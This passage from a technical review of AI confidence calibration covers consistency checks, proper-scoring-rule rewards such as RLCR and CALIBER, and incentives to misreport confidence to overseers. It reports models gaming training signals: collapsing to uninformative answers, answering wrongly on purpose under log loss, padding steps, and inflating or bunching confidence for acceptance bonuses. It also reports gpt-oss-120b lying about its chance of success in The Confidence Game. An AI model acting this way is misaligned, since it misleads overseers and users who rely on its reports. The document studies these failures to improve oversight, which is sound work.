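Paleka and colleagues tested whether repairing incoherent forecasts from GPT-4o mini improves their accuracy, as it should if better forecasts always exist. For each question, their program wrote related questions, collected the model's answers, found the coherent set of probabilities that the imaginary bettor would choose, and returned the new probability for the original question. This reduced violations of the checks it used, most of all for negation. It didn't reliably reduce violations of other checks or improve the Brier score.

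That result is compatible with the theorem. The guarantee covers the total loss on all the related questions, but the program returned only one of the answers. If the model answers the original question well and the related questions badly, the repair makes the original answer worse. When Dragonevskiy tried to repair a small model's answers, reconciling statements with their negations raised accuracy by 8.5 points, but reconciling paraphrases lowered it by 3.3.

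### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Suppose a model's steps are right 70% of the time, but it gives each step a 0.95 probability of being correct, a 0.05 probability of being faulty, and each pair of successive steps a 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90 probability of both being correct. The model passes the negation check and the conditional check, and it can pass every other consistency check by calculating all its answers from the same false error rate. More generally, Kato (2026) states in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* that a check without outcomes can show that a model is miscalibrated, but a pass means only that the model's calibration is "not refuted".

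A model can fail a consistency check even if its answers to each question are calibrated. Suppose half of a model's steps are valid. When asked for the probability that a step is valid, the model answers 1 for every valid step and 0 for every faulty one, but it always answers 0.5 when asked for the probability that a step is faulty. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, since half of the steps are faulty, but the two probabilities for each step add up to 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1.

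Averages over many steps allow a firmer conclusion. If the "valid" answers average 0.90 and the "faulty" answers average 0.25, the two averages add up to 1.15. The true shares of valid and faulty steps must add up to 1, so the errors in the two averages add up to at least 0.15. The answers don't show how that error is divided between the two questions. Kato derived stronger lower bounds of this kind and tested them on four systems that assign probabilities to text labels. In all seven comparisons that met a criterion set in advance, the bound showed some miscalibration, between 0.029 and 0.194.

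Very high confidence passes some checks automatically, because 1 × 1 = 1. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports this for a Qwen reasoning model on questions that require two facts. Supplying the first fact makes a question easier, so confidence shouldn't fall. The model's stated confidence fell in only 4.9% of cases, while confidence based on agreement among 16 sampled answers fell in 31%, though some of those falls are probably noise from using only 16 samples. An overseer using this check would have chosen stated confidence, even though sampled agreement was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.56.

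Other checks do catch a model that is certain of everything. When Matta and colleagues added up the model's stated confidence in its different answers to one question, the total differed from 1 by 5.1 on average. High confidence in one answer should mean low confidence in the others, so a model that rates them all near 1 fails the check. This is a reason to ask the model how likely a step is to contain an error, as well as how likely it is to be valid.

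### What happens when developers train against the checks

Developers can use consistency violations as a training signal, since measuring them requires no labels. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an earlier paper by Andrews, proposes penalizing a model by the size of the best Dutch book, which is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's stated probabilities. Dragonevskiy tried a version of this on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, while also training it on questions with known answers. The penalty was based on the guaranteed profit from two kinds of pair, a statement with its negation and the same statement in two question formats.

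The median violation on new negation pairs fell to 0.003, compared with 0.33 for a model trained only on the known answers. But two of the four runs achieved this without tracking the truth, and their accuracy on questions about chains of comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found that models could fail this way either by giving 0.5 to everything, which is coherent but useless, or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

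Adding a Brier score on statements with known truth values largely fixed this. Eight of ten runs avoided collapse, the median violation was 0.0015, and factual accuracy was 85%, compared with 83% for the model trained without the penalty. Violations also fell on a kind of check not used in training, chains such as "A is higher than B, and B is higher than C". Paleka and colleagues found less transfer, perhaps because they adjusted the model's answers afterwards instead of training the model itself. With the 7-billion-parameter model, though, one run in four still collapsed.

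Even before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model had almost no violations within a single question format. Much of this consistency came from unwarranted certainty, since Dragonevskiy found that the model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere, including on questions about invented people and objects.

### Making the checks harder to game

A model that sees two related questions together can make the second answer fit the first. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, its incoherence almost vanished. Asking related questions together may improve forecasts, but it removes the evidence a consistency check depends on. An overseer should therefore ask each question in a fresh context, where the model can't see its other answers. This prevents the model from fitting one answer to another, but it can still apply the same inflated error rate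 to every question.

A model might also recognise the standard form of a check. An overseer could ask for the probability that the first error is at step 3 instead of asking "is step 3 faulty?" The answer should be 0.081 if the model's confidence in each step is 0.9, as calculated earlier. The overseer could also rename the variables, change the question format, or place the question among unrelated ones. Format affects answers even from models with no reason to hide anything. Dragonevskiy's 7-billion-parameter model answered yes-or-no and true-or-false versions of the same question so differently that a bettor could guarantee a profit above 0.25 on 13% of statements.

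Disguising a question can change its meaning. "Faulty" may cover a step that is correct but badly explained, in which case the probabilities for "correct" and "faulty" needn't add up to 1. Errors in the set-up can also look like incoherence. In one of Dragonevskiy's early runs, an answer option matched the first letters of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers. The overseer should test each pair of questions on steps with known outcomes before treating a violation as the model's mistake.

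Developers who train against some checks can keep others for testing only. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing checks at random during training, or having an adversary choose the ones the model is likely to fail. A model that has merely learned the trained patterns should do worse on the rest. But in Dragonevskiy's first experiment, the runs that were coherent but detached from the truth also had few violations on the untrained chains of comparisons. The questions with known answers revealed the problem, which held-out checks alone would have missed.

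## Training models with scoring rules as rewards

Developers can make a proper score part of the training reward, so that the model itself learns to state better numbers. Damani and colleagues do this in a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

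reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the usual RLVR reward, and the second subtracts the Brier loss.

### Why likelier answers earn more

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The model does best by reporting q = p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right earns an average of 0.49 if the model reports a confidence of 0.7, while an answer with a 0.3 chance earns 0.09 if it reports 0.3. Reporting a confidence of 1 in the first answer would lower its average reward to 0.40.

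The log loss doesn't work in the same way. The table shows the average reward for an honest report under three reward schemes.

| Chance of being right | RLVR | Correctness minus Brier loss | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the log loss, a model with an even chance of being right earns −0.19 on average for an honest attempt. If it deliberately writes a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0, it earns 0. An honest attempt earns more only when the chance of being right is above about 0.65. A larger reward for right answers lowers that threshold but can't remove it, because the expected log loss rises too steeply when the chance of being right is near zero.

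Damani and colleagues prove that if the score is bounded, a large enough reward for correctness always outweighs the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. For the Brier loss, weighting correctness and the loss equally is just enough. If the Brier loss counted double, a model with a chance p of being right would earn 2p² − p on average by reporting its confidence honestly. This is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5, so the model would do better by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. A developer could also bound the log loss by limiting confidence to between 0.01 and 0.99, but the reward for a right answer would then have to be about 4.6 instead of 1.

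Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five draws from a random source with five possible results and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. After training with the log loss, it did so nearly every time, which made its ECE perfect and its accuracy zero. After training with the Brier loss, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the log loss caused no such collapse, and accuracy was 59.5% with the log loss and 62.1% with the Brier loss. Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. Training can reinforce deliberate failure only if the model tries it.

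When an RLVR model was trained only for calibration, using the Brier loss without the correctness term, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero.

### Forecasters who can influence the outcome

Deliberate failure is rewarded because the model chooses the answer whose correctness it forecasts, whereas proper scoring rules assume that forecasters can't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a related case in which the forecast itself changes the outcome.

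Suppose a user gives an agent more time when its forecast is more confident, so that its chance of success is 0.64 + 0.2q when it states a probability of q. The only honest forecast is 0.8, because 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8, and its expected Brier loss is 0.160. Forecasting 0.9 raises the chance of success to 0.82 and lowers the expected loss to 0.154, the minimum. The agent therefore does best by overstating its chance of success by 8 percentage points, even though the Brier score is strictly proper.

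Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has cases like this, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In their simulations with a score equivalent to Brier's, errors above 5–10% were common. For a yes-or-no outcome, the gap between the best-scoring report and the true chance is

q − f(q) = f′(q) × G′(q) / G″(q)

where f(q) is the chance of success after a report of q, and G is the convex curve behind the scoring rule. In the example, the influence f′ is 0.2, the slope G′ at 0.9 is 0.8 and the curvature G″ is 2, which gives 0.08. An evaluator can shrink the gap by choosing a curve that bends sharply relative to its slope. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no outcomes this can bring the best report as close to honesty as desired, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. With three or more outcomes it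 can't.

Whether a step is valid is a yes-or-no question, so the more favourable result applies. But a model that writes its own steps can also influence its score by choosing which steps to write. An honest report on a step with a 0.7 chance of being valid has an expected Brier loss of 0.21, while restating a given fact with full confidence has a loss of zero. A reward based on the average loss per step would therefore encourage the model to pad its work with such restatements. Developers can avoid this by freezing the text of the steps before they train the confidence numbers.

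### Results of RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed some of the necessary passages from many of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. For comparison, they trained a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right.

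| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the unfamiliar questions, it more than halved the calibration error, but the remaining error of 0.21 is still large. Most of the improvement in the Brier score on HotpotQA came from correcting the overall level of confidence. The score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, and stating 62% confidence for every answer would have lowered it to about 0.235.

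The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they asked the RLVR model to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Other ways to train with a proper score

A log score is safe to use as a reward if the model can't change its answer to improve its score. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first, treats that answer as fixed, and rewards only the confidence the model states afterwards. It uses the log score, with limits on the confidence to avoid infinite losses. On TriviaQA, this lowered Llama-3-8B's ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

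*ConfTuner*, by Li and colleagues, uses ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. It reads the probability that the model gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100 and calculates

loss = Σᵢ πᵢ (y − i/100)²

where πᵢ is the probability of stating i%. A single answer thus provides feedback on all 101 confidence levels, whereas reinforcement learning gives feedback only on the level the model happened to state. The results varied by model. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B.

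Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, started from the choice between answering and saying "I don't know". Suppose a user wants an answer only if its chance of being right is above t. A reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining gives the model the same threshold. They first tried a similar reward and stated t in the prompt, but the model largely ignored it. They then had the model state a confidence q, treated it as declining whenever q was below t, and averaged the reward over all values of t. With every threshold equally likely, the average is

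2qy − q² = y − (q − y)²

which is exactly the RLCR reward. This is the earlier result about averaging over decision thresholds, with the reward for correctness now following from the same calculation. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, a smoothed version of ECE was 0.18 for Qwen3-4B trained this way and 0.56 after RLVR. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 39.5% compared with 36.1%.

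### Training confidence in parts of a solution

All of these rewards score a single confidence in the final answer. Wu and colleagues also asked the model to divide its written solution into parts and state a confidence in each. They had no labels for the parts, so they combined the confidences into one, either by multiplying them or by taking the lowest, and scored it against whether the final answer was correct. To test the results, they had GPT-5 judge each part of the model's solutions to BeyondAIME problems.

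| Training | AUROC for parts | Smoothed ECE for parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Product of the confidences | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Lowest confidence | 0.79 | 0.26 |

Training on final answers therefore gave the model some ability to find its weak points, but the reward doesn't determine the rating of each part. The ratings multiply to about 0.11 whether all ten parts are rated 0.8 or nine are rated 1 and one is rated 0.11. Both patterns earn the same reward, but only the second shows an overseer which part to check.

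Using the lowest step confidence as the confidence in the whole solution favours the second pattern, but it rewards the model for misreporting its confidence in individual steps. If ten steps each have a 0.9 chance of being valid given the earlier ones, the whole solution has about a 0.35 chance of being valid. To earn the best score, the model would have to rate one of the steps at 0.35, which would no longer be its confidence in that step.

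Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, give feedback during the solution instead. Their method, RLCM, stops the reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately, several times at each point. The share of right answers shows how promising the partial solution is. A probe on the model's activations supplies a confidence at the same points. The model's reward is its usual reward for a right final answer plus a small multiple of

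average confidence where the share is at least ½ − average confidence where the share is below ½

For example, if the shares at four points are 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and the probe gives 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the gap is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

This gap isn't a proper score, because it is largest when confidence is 1 at every promising point and 0 at every other point, whatever the actual chances. Calibration has to come from the probe, which is trained separately to minimize log loss against the observed shares. The reward favors reasoning that makes it easier for the probe to tell promising points from unpromising ones.

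*CALIBER* asks the model for its confidence twice. It scores the number stated before reasoning against the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeed, and the number stated after answering against whether that answer is right. Before any reasoning, the two targets have the same expected value, but the share is less noisy. Once the model has reasoned, they can differ widely. If half the model's attempts at a problem usually succeed but this one has run into a contradiction, scoring against the share would still reward a confidence of 0.5.

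With a 7-billion-parameter model, CALIBER's final confidence on mathematics problems had an ECE of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.092 and 0.75 for RLCR. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods did about equally well. Swapping the targets barely changed the smaller model's ECE on mathematics (0.024), but raised its ECE on trivia questions from 0.082 to 0.128. With the larger model, a method that asked for confidence only before reasoning performed much like the base-rate forecaster, with an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.51.

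The same principle could extend to intermediate steps. Success forecasts could be scored against the results of rollouts, and step confidence against step labels. None of these methods trained a model's stated confidence on step labels.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

In theory, adding the Brier loss doesn't change which answer is best. But Wang, Zuo and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration when they changed its weight, and no setting was clearly better on both. RLCR also did worse than RLCM on AIME. On the 2024 problems, it had 47.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.24, compared with 49.2% and 0.06 for RLCM.

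The ECEs of RLCR and RLCM aren't directly comparable, because RLCR's confidence was a number the model wrote and RLCM's came from a probe. A probe fitted to an ordinary RLVR model had an ECE of 0.11 on the same problems, so much of RLCM's advantage could be achieved without any training for calibration. On the easier MATH-500 problems, RLCR's written numbers were better calibrated than RLCM's probe, with an ECE of 0.07 versus 0.13.

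Wang, Zuo and colleagues also ran a fairer test in which every version used a probe. Applying the Brier loss at intermediate points gave 49.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.06 on the 2024 problems, practically the same as RLCM, though RLCM was better calibrated on the 2025 problems. Applying it only at the end gave slightly higher accuracy (49.6%) but an ECE of 0.22. Using a probe therefore doesn't explain the whole difference, and giving feedback during the solution seems to matter more than replacing the Brier loss.

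Several groups have compared RLCR with RLVR on the same model, including Lee and Lee (2026) in *RL-ARC* and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The table shows results on tasks similar to the training data. All rows except the first use mathematics problems.

| Source | Model | Accuracy: RLVR | Accuracy: RLCR | ECE: RLVR | ECE: RLCR |
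|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues (HotpotQA) | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues | R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 62.1% | 61.0% | 0.13 (probe) | 0.19 |
| *CALIBER* | Command R7B | 78.9% | 78.6% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| *CALIBER* | North Mini Code, 30B | 83.3% | 82.6% | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
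| Lee and Lee | R1-distilled Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.32 | 0.14 |

RLCR had lower accuracy in eight of the nine comparisons. The drop was about two points or less except for the distilled Llama model, which lost more than seven. RLCR improved calibration in every comparison where the model wrote both numbers.

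The reward formula may partly explain the small loss in accuracy. When the model states a confidence of q, a right answer gets 2q more reward than a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.1 on a hard problem, the difference is 0.2, compared with 1 under RLVR. RLCR may therefore train the model less strongly on problems it rarely solves, such as those in AIME. Some training algorithms rescale rewards for each problem, which would reduce this effect.

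A few larger losses probably have a different cause. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the 30-billion-parameter model in *CALIBER* got 43% right after RLCR and 60% after RLVR. Wang, Zuo and colleagues found a larger drop, from 36% to 17%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Damani and colleagues noticed a similar problem in a variant of RLCR they trained on mathematics, where the model often found the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning to the prompt raised its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 43.8% to 49.8%. If the same fault affected the GPQA results, those drops reflect errors in formatting answers more than a loss of scientific knowledge.

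Lee and Lee tried to reduce the loss of accuracy and the remaining overconfidence by asking for a second number, the model's confidence in its reasoning. Their reward adds a penalty for any gap between the two numbers when the answer is right, and for high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This raised accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B from 54.8% to 56.5% and lowered ECE from 0.22 to 0.18. But the combined reward isn't proper. If both extra penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 0.7 chance of being right would do best by stating a confidence of about 0.58. Some of the improvement in calibration could therefore come from a push toward lower numbers, which helps only while the model is overconfident. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the reasoning was valid.

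### Confidence levels that models rarely try

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence level only if the model sometimes states it. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open-weight models before any calibration training. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and their confidence levels clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

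They show how this slows learning. If the model states level i with probability πᵢ and that level earns an average reward uᵢ, the push toward it is

πᵢ (uᵢ − average reward over all levels)

Suppose an answer has an even chance of being right. With the Brier loss as a negative reward, stating 0.50 earns −0.25 on average and stating 0.95 earns about −0.45. If the model states each half the time, the push toward 0.50 is 0.05. If it states 0.50 only 2% of the time, the push is 0.004, about 13 times weaker, even though the difference in reward is the same. The formula also describes *ConfTuner*'s loss. Calculating the loss over all confidence levels removes sampling noise, but rarely used levels still get small updates. That may be one reason *ConfTuner* helped Qwen2.5-7B less.

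When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but the model kept using only a few distinct confidence values. AUROC didn't rise during training, though on their mathematics tests it was 0.82 for the trained model and 0.72 for the original. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. It uses equal numbers of examples for each confidence level, so that the model gets used to stating all of them, and trains the model to imitate the reasoning only in correct solutions. Starting RLCR from this model instead of the original lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other tasks.

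CalibSFT's fine-tuning target is the average of the model's success rate on the question and whether the particular answer was right. This average has the correct expected value for a model that knows only the question. But a model that can tell its answer is right would learn to state 0.7 rather than 1 on a question it solves 40% of the time. *CALIBER* avoids this error by using the two targets for separate numbers. In CalibSFT, the later reinforcement learning has to correct it.

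### An estimate of correctness or a learned habit

A model trained with these rewards might learn to estimate whether its answers are right, or it might learn a simpler habit, such as stating lower numbers whenever a prompt asks for its confidence. Since most models start out overconfident, the habit would lower ECE on many unfamiliar tasks too. It wouldn't raise AUROC, so AUROC on unfamiliar tasks is a better test of whether the model learned to estimate correctness.

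On that test, the models seem to have learned more than a habit. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR raised average AUROC from 0.50 to 0.68 on six unfamiliar datasets. After training only on trivia, the model in *Rewarding Doubt* improved its AUROC on medical questions from 0.51 to 0.66. Wu and colleagues trained only on mathematics, and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Li and colleagues found that their training carried over from percentages to the words "high", "medium" and "low".

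The confidence scale transfers to new tasks less well than the ranking of answers by confidence. The trivia-trained model's AUROC on CommonsenseQA rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but its ECE was 0.29, practically the same as before. On SimpleQA, the 7-billion-parameter model in *CALIBER* was right only 5% of the time. Its ECE was 0.55 after RLCR and 0.30 after CALIBER, which implies an average confidence of about 60% and 35% respectively. After RLCR, a model's confidence in its different answers to the same unfamiliar question often added up to more than 1, a sign of incoherence. A model trained in these ways would therefore still need recalibration for each new kind of task.

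These tests can't rule out a habit tied to being graded. In each test, the model was asked directly for its confidence, much as in training, and had nothing to gain from giving a high number. Developers could check for such a habit by asking the model for its confidence in steps during ordinary work, without the trained format, and comparing its answers with a probe's.

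## When the model gains from being believed

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the score is all the model gains from its report. In practice, reporting high confidence can bring other gains. An agent can carry on if an overseer accepts its step, but loses time if the overseer rejects it. Users give more work to agents that sound sure, and many reward models score confident wording higher. If training rewards any of these gains, the model can learn to raise its stated confidence regardless of whether the step is right.

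### Adding a reward for acceptance to a proper score

Suppose developers score step confidence with the Brier loss, weighted by λ, and the model also gains b for each unit of confidence it states. This would happen if the chance that an overseer accepts a step rose steadily with the stated number. For a step with probability p of being valid, the expected reward for reporting q is

bq − λ[(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]

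Its derivative is b − 2λ(q − p), so the best report is

q = p + b/(2λ)

With λ = 1 and b = 0.2, the model does best by adding 0.1 to every probability. Raising 0.7 to 0.8 adds 0.01 to its expected Brier loss but 0.02 to its bonus. Even a tiny bonus makes some exaggeration worthwhile, because small shifts from the honest report barely raise the expected loss. A shift of 0.01 raises it by only 0.0001.

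Recalibration can undo a constant shift. The overseer's map will show that steps rated 0.8 are right 70% of the time, and the order of the steps stays the same. The correction fails only near the limits of the scale. In this example, the model reports 1 for every step with a true probability of 0.9 or more, so no map can separate those steps.

The log score limits exaggeration more than the Brier score does when confidence is high. For a proper score built from a convex curve G, the shift is b/(λG″(q)), so a curve that bends more sharply allows less exaggeration. The Brier score has a constant curvature of 2, while the log score's curvature is 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit as q approaches 1, so the report never reaches 1. The table shows the best reports with λ = 1 and b = 0.2.

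| True probability | Best report, Brier score | Best report, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

A single map from reported to actual confidence also requires the bonus to be the same for every step. If the model gains 0.2 per unit of confidence on some steps and nothing on others, a report of 0.8 under the Brier score could mean an actual confidence of 0.7 or 0.8.

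### A bonus for clearing a threshold

Overseers often accept every step above some threshold t, which gives the model a fixed bonus B for reaching t and nothing for going further. A step with p above t already clears it, so honesty is still best there. Below t, the model has two sensible choices. It can report p and forgo the bonus, or report exactly t, which adds λ(t − p)² to its expected loss. It does better by reporting t whenever

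B > λ(t − p)²

With t = 0.9, p = 0.7 and λ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.2² = 0.04, so any bonus above 0.04 is enough. That threshold is small compared with the reward of 1 that RLCR, the training method of Damani and colleagues, gives for a right answer. Under the log score, the bonus would have to exceed about 0.15.

With a bonus of 0.04, the model reports 0.9 for every step whose true probability is between 0.7 and 0.9. A bonus of 0.16 extends that range down to 0.5. With a bonus of 0.81, the model does best by reporting 0.9 even for a step that is certainly wrong.

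Unlike the constant shift, this bunching destroys information. Suppose the steps' true probabilities of being correct are spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, but the model reports 0.9 for all of them. Recalibration correctly lowers the reports to 0.8, but every step still has the same number. With honest reports, an overseer who has time to check half of the steps would choose those below 0.8 and find, on average, 25 errors per hundred checks. With bunched reports, the overseer has to choose at random and finds 20.

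Recalibration also changes what the model gains from each report. Suppose the overseer learns that steps reported at 0.9 are correct 80% of the time, and raises the acceptance threshold to 0.95. A model that adapts will then report 0.95 for every step in which its actual confidence is between 0.75 and 0.95. The old recalibration map does not cover these new reports, so a map works only for the acceptance rule under which the overseer collected the data.

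Developers can weaken the incentive by raising λ, the weight on the score. With a bonus of 0.04, they have to raise λ from 1 to 16 to shrink the affected range from 0.2 to 0.05. They can also choose a score that puts more weight on thresholds just below t, since the expected score a model loses by reporting t instead of p depends only on the weight on thresholds between p and t.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows how to pay forecasters who have a stake in the decision. In one example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and in a banquet hall otherwise. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so gains from predicting rain. Boutilier proves that honesty is optimal exactly when the payment for the forecast equals a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the resulting decision. In the example with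 steps, developers would subtract B from the reward for every step the overseer accepts.

The remedy depends on knowing B. If B is 0.04 and developers subtract 0.03, the remaining 0.01 still leads the model to report 0.9 for steps whose honest confidence is between 0.8 and 0.9. If they subtract 0.05, the model reports just under 0.9 for steps between 0.9 and 1, because acceptance now gives it a net loss. Boutilier proves that if the decision maker knows the forecaster's gain from each decision to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can't gain more than 2δ by misreporting. A score that curves sharply near the threshold also keeps the model's best report close to the honest one, and small misreports there do little harm because the decision maker is nearly indifferent between accepting and rejecting the step. Keeping the threshold secret reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't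 remove it.

Developers know B when they set both rewards themselves, but not when the gain comes from a reward model that gives confident answers higher scores or from users who return to an agent that sounds sure.

### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a case in which no score penalizes the agent for misreporting its confidence, and only concern for its reputation deters it. A user has a task worth 1. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50, or pay an agent 0.10 to try. The agent succeeds with probability 0.85 on easy tasks and 0.15 on hard ones. It knows which kind of task it has and reports one of those two probabilities to the user. She is better off delegating when the chance of success is above 0.60.

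The agent earns its fee whether or not it succeeds. Some agents always report honestly, while others report whatever earns them the most over two rounds. Agents also differ in ability, which determines how often they get easy tasks. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has. She learns from its results, which she sees only if she delegates.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round, meaning that if all agents reported honestly, a strategic one could do at least as well by lying. If the user expects honesty, she always takes a high report to mean that the task is easy. Easy tasks fail 15% of the time, so she blames any failure on bad luck. An agent with a hard task can therefore claim 0.85, collect the fee and keep its reputation when it fails.

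Once the user allows for lies, an agent that fails can lose the next fee. If the first fee has weight δ and the second 1 − δ, and one failure would end the user's trust, a false high report gains the agent δ times the fee now and loses it 1 − δ times the fee with probability 0.85. In equilibrium, the agent exaggerates its confidence on every hard task if δ > 0.85(1 − δ), or δ above about 0.46. Below that, it exaggerates some of the time. An agent whose reputation would survive a failure exaggerates on every hard task, whatever δ is.

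An agent can also gain by understating its confidence, because a user who doesn't delegate never sees the agent fail. In equilibrium, an agent does this only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

### What a language model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the agent. They gave it the true chance of success, so any false report had to come from the incentive rather than a poor estimate. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the first fee, the model reported 0.85 on 56% of the tasks where its true chance was 0.15. It reported 0.15 on fewer than 2% of the easy tasks, where its true chance was 0.85.

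The model lied less than the theory predicts. In states where the only equilibrium was to exaggerate on every hard task, it exaggerated 72% of the time. One reason may be that it underestimated how often the user would delegate after a high report. In its replies, it put the chance at about 68% on average, in states where she was certain to delegate. It may also have lied less because it expected a failure to damage its reputation, even where the damage would have made no difference.

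The rate depends on the prompt. Under four other wordings, the model exaggerated on between 62% and 86% of hard tasks. All of these prompts stated the payoffs, and the main one also told the model it was a strategic agent and should maximize its payoff. The experiment shows what this model does when told to pursue the incentive, and is weaker evidence about what models learn to do without being told.

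In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its own chances. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once with a plain request for its confidence and once as an agent in the game.

| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
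| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from the fall in accuracy. Average confidence rose by less than four points. Arghal and colleagues couldn't explain the fall in accuracy. Most of it remained when they shortened the game prompt, lifted its length limit or removed its instruction to reason.

The loss of discrimination is more serious. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers halved. The game has no penalty for reporting above the threshold, here 0.60, and 56% of the reports in it were exactly 1. Under the Brier score with a threshold bonus, reports would bunch at the threshold, because raising them further would worsen the expected score.

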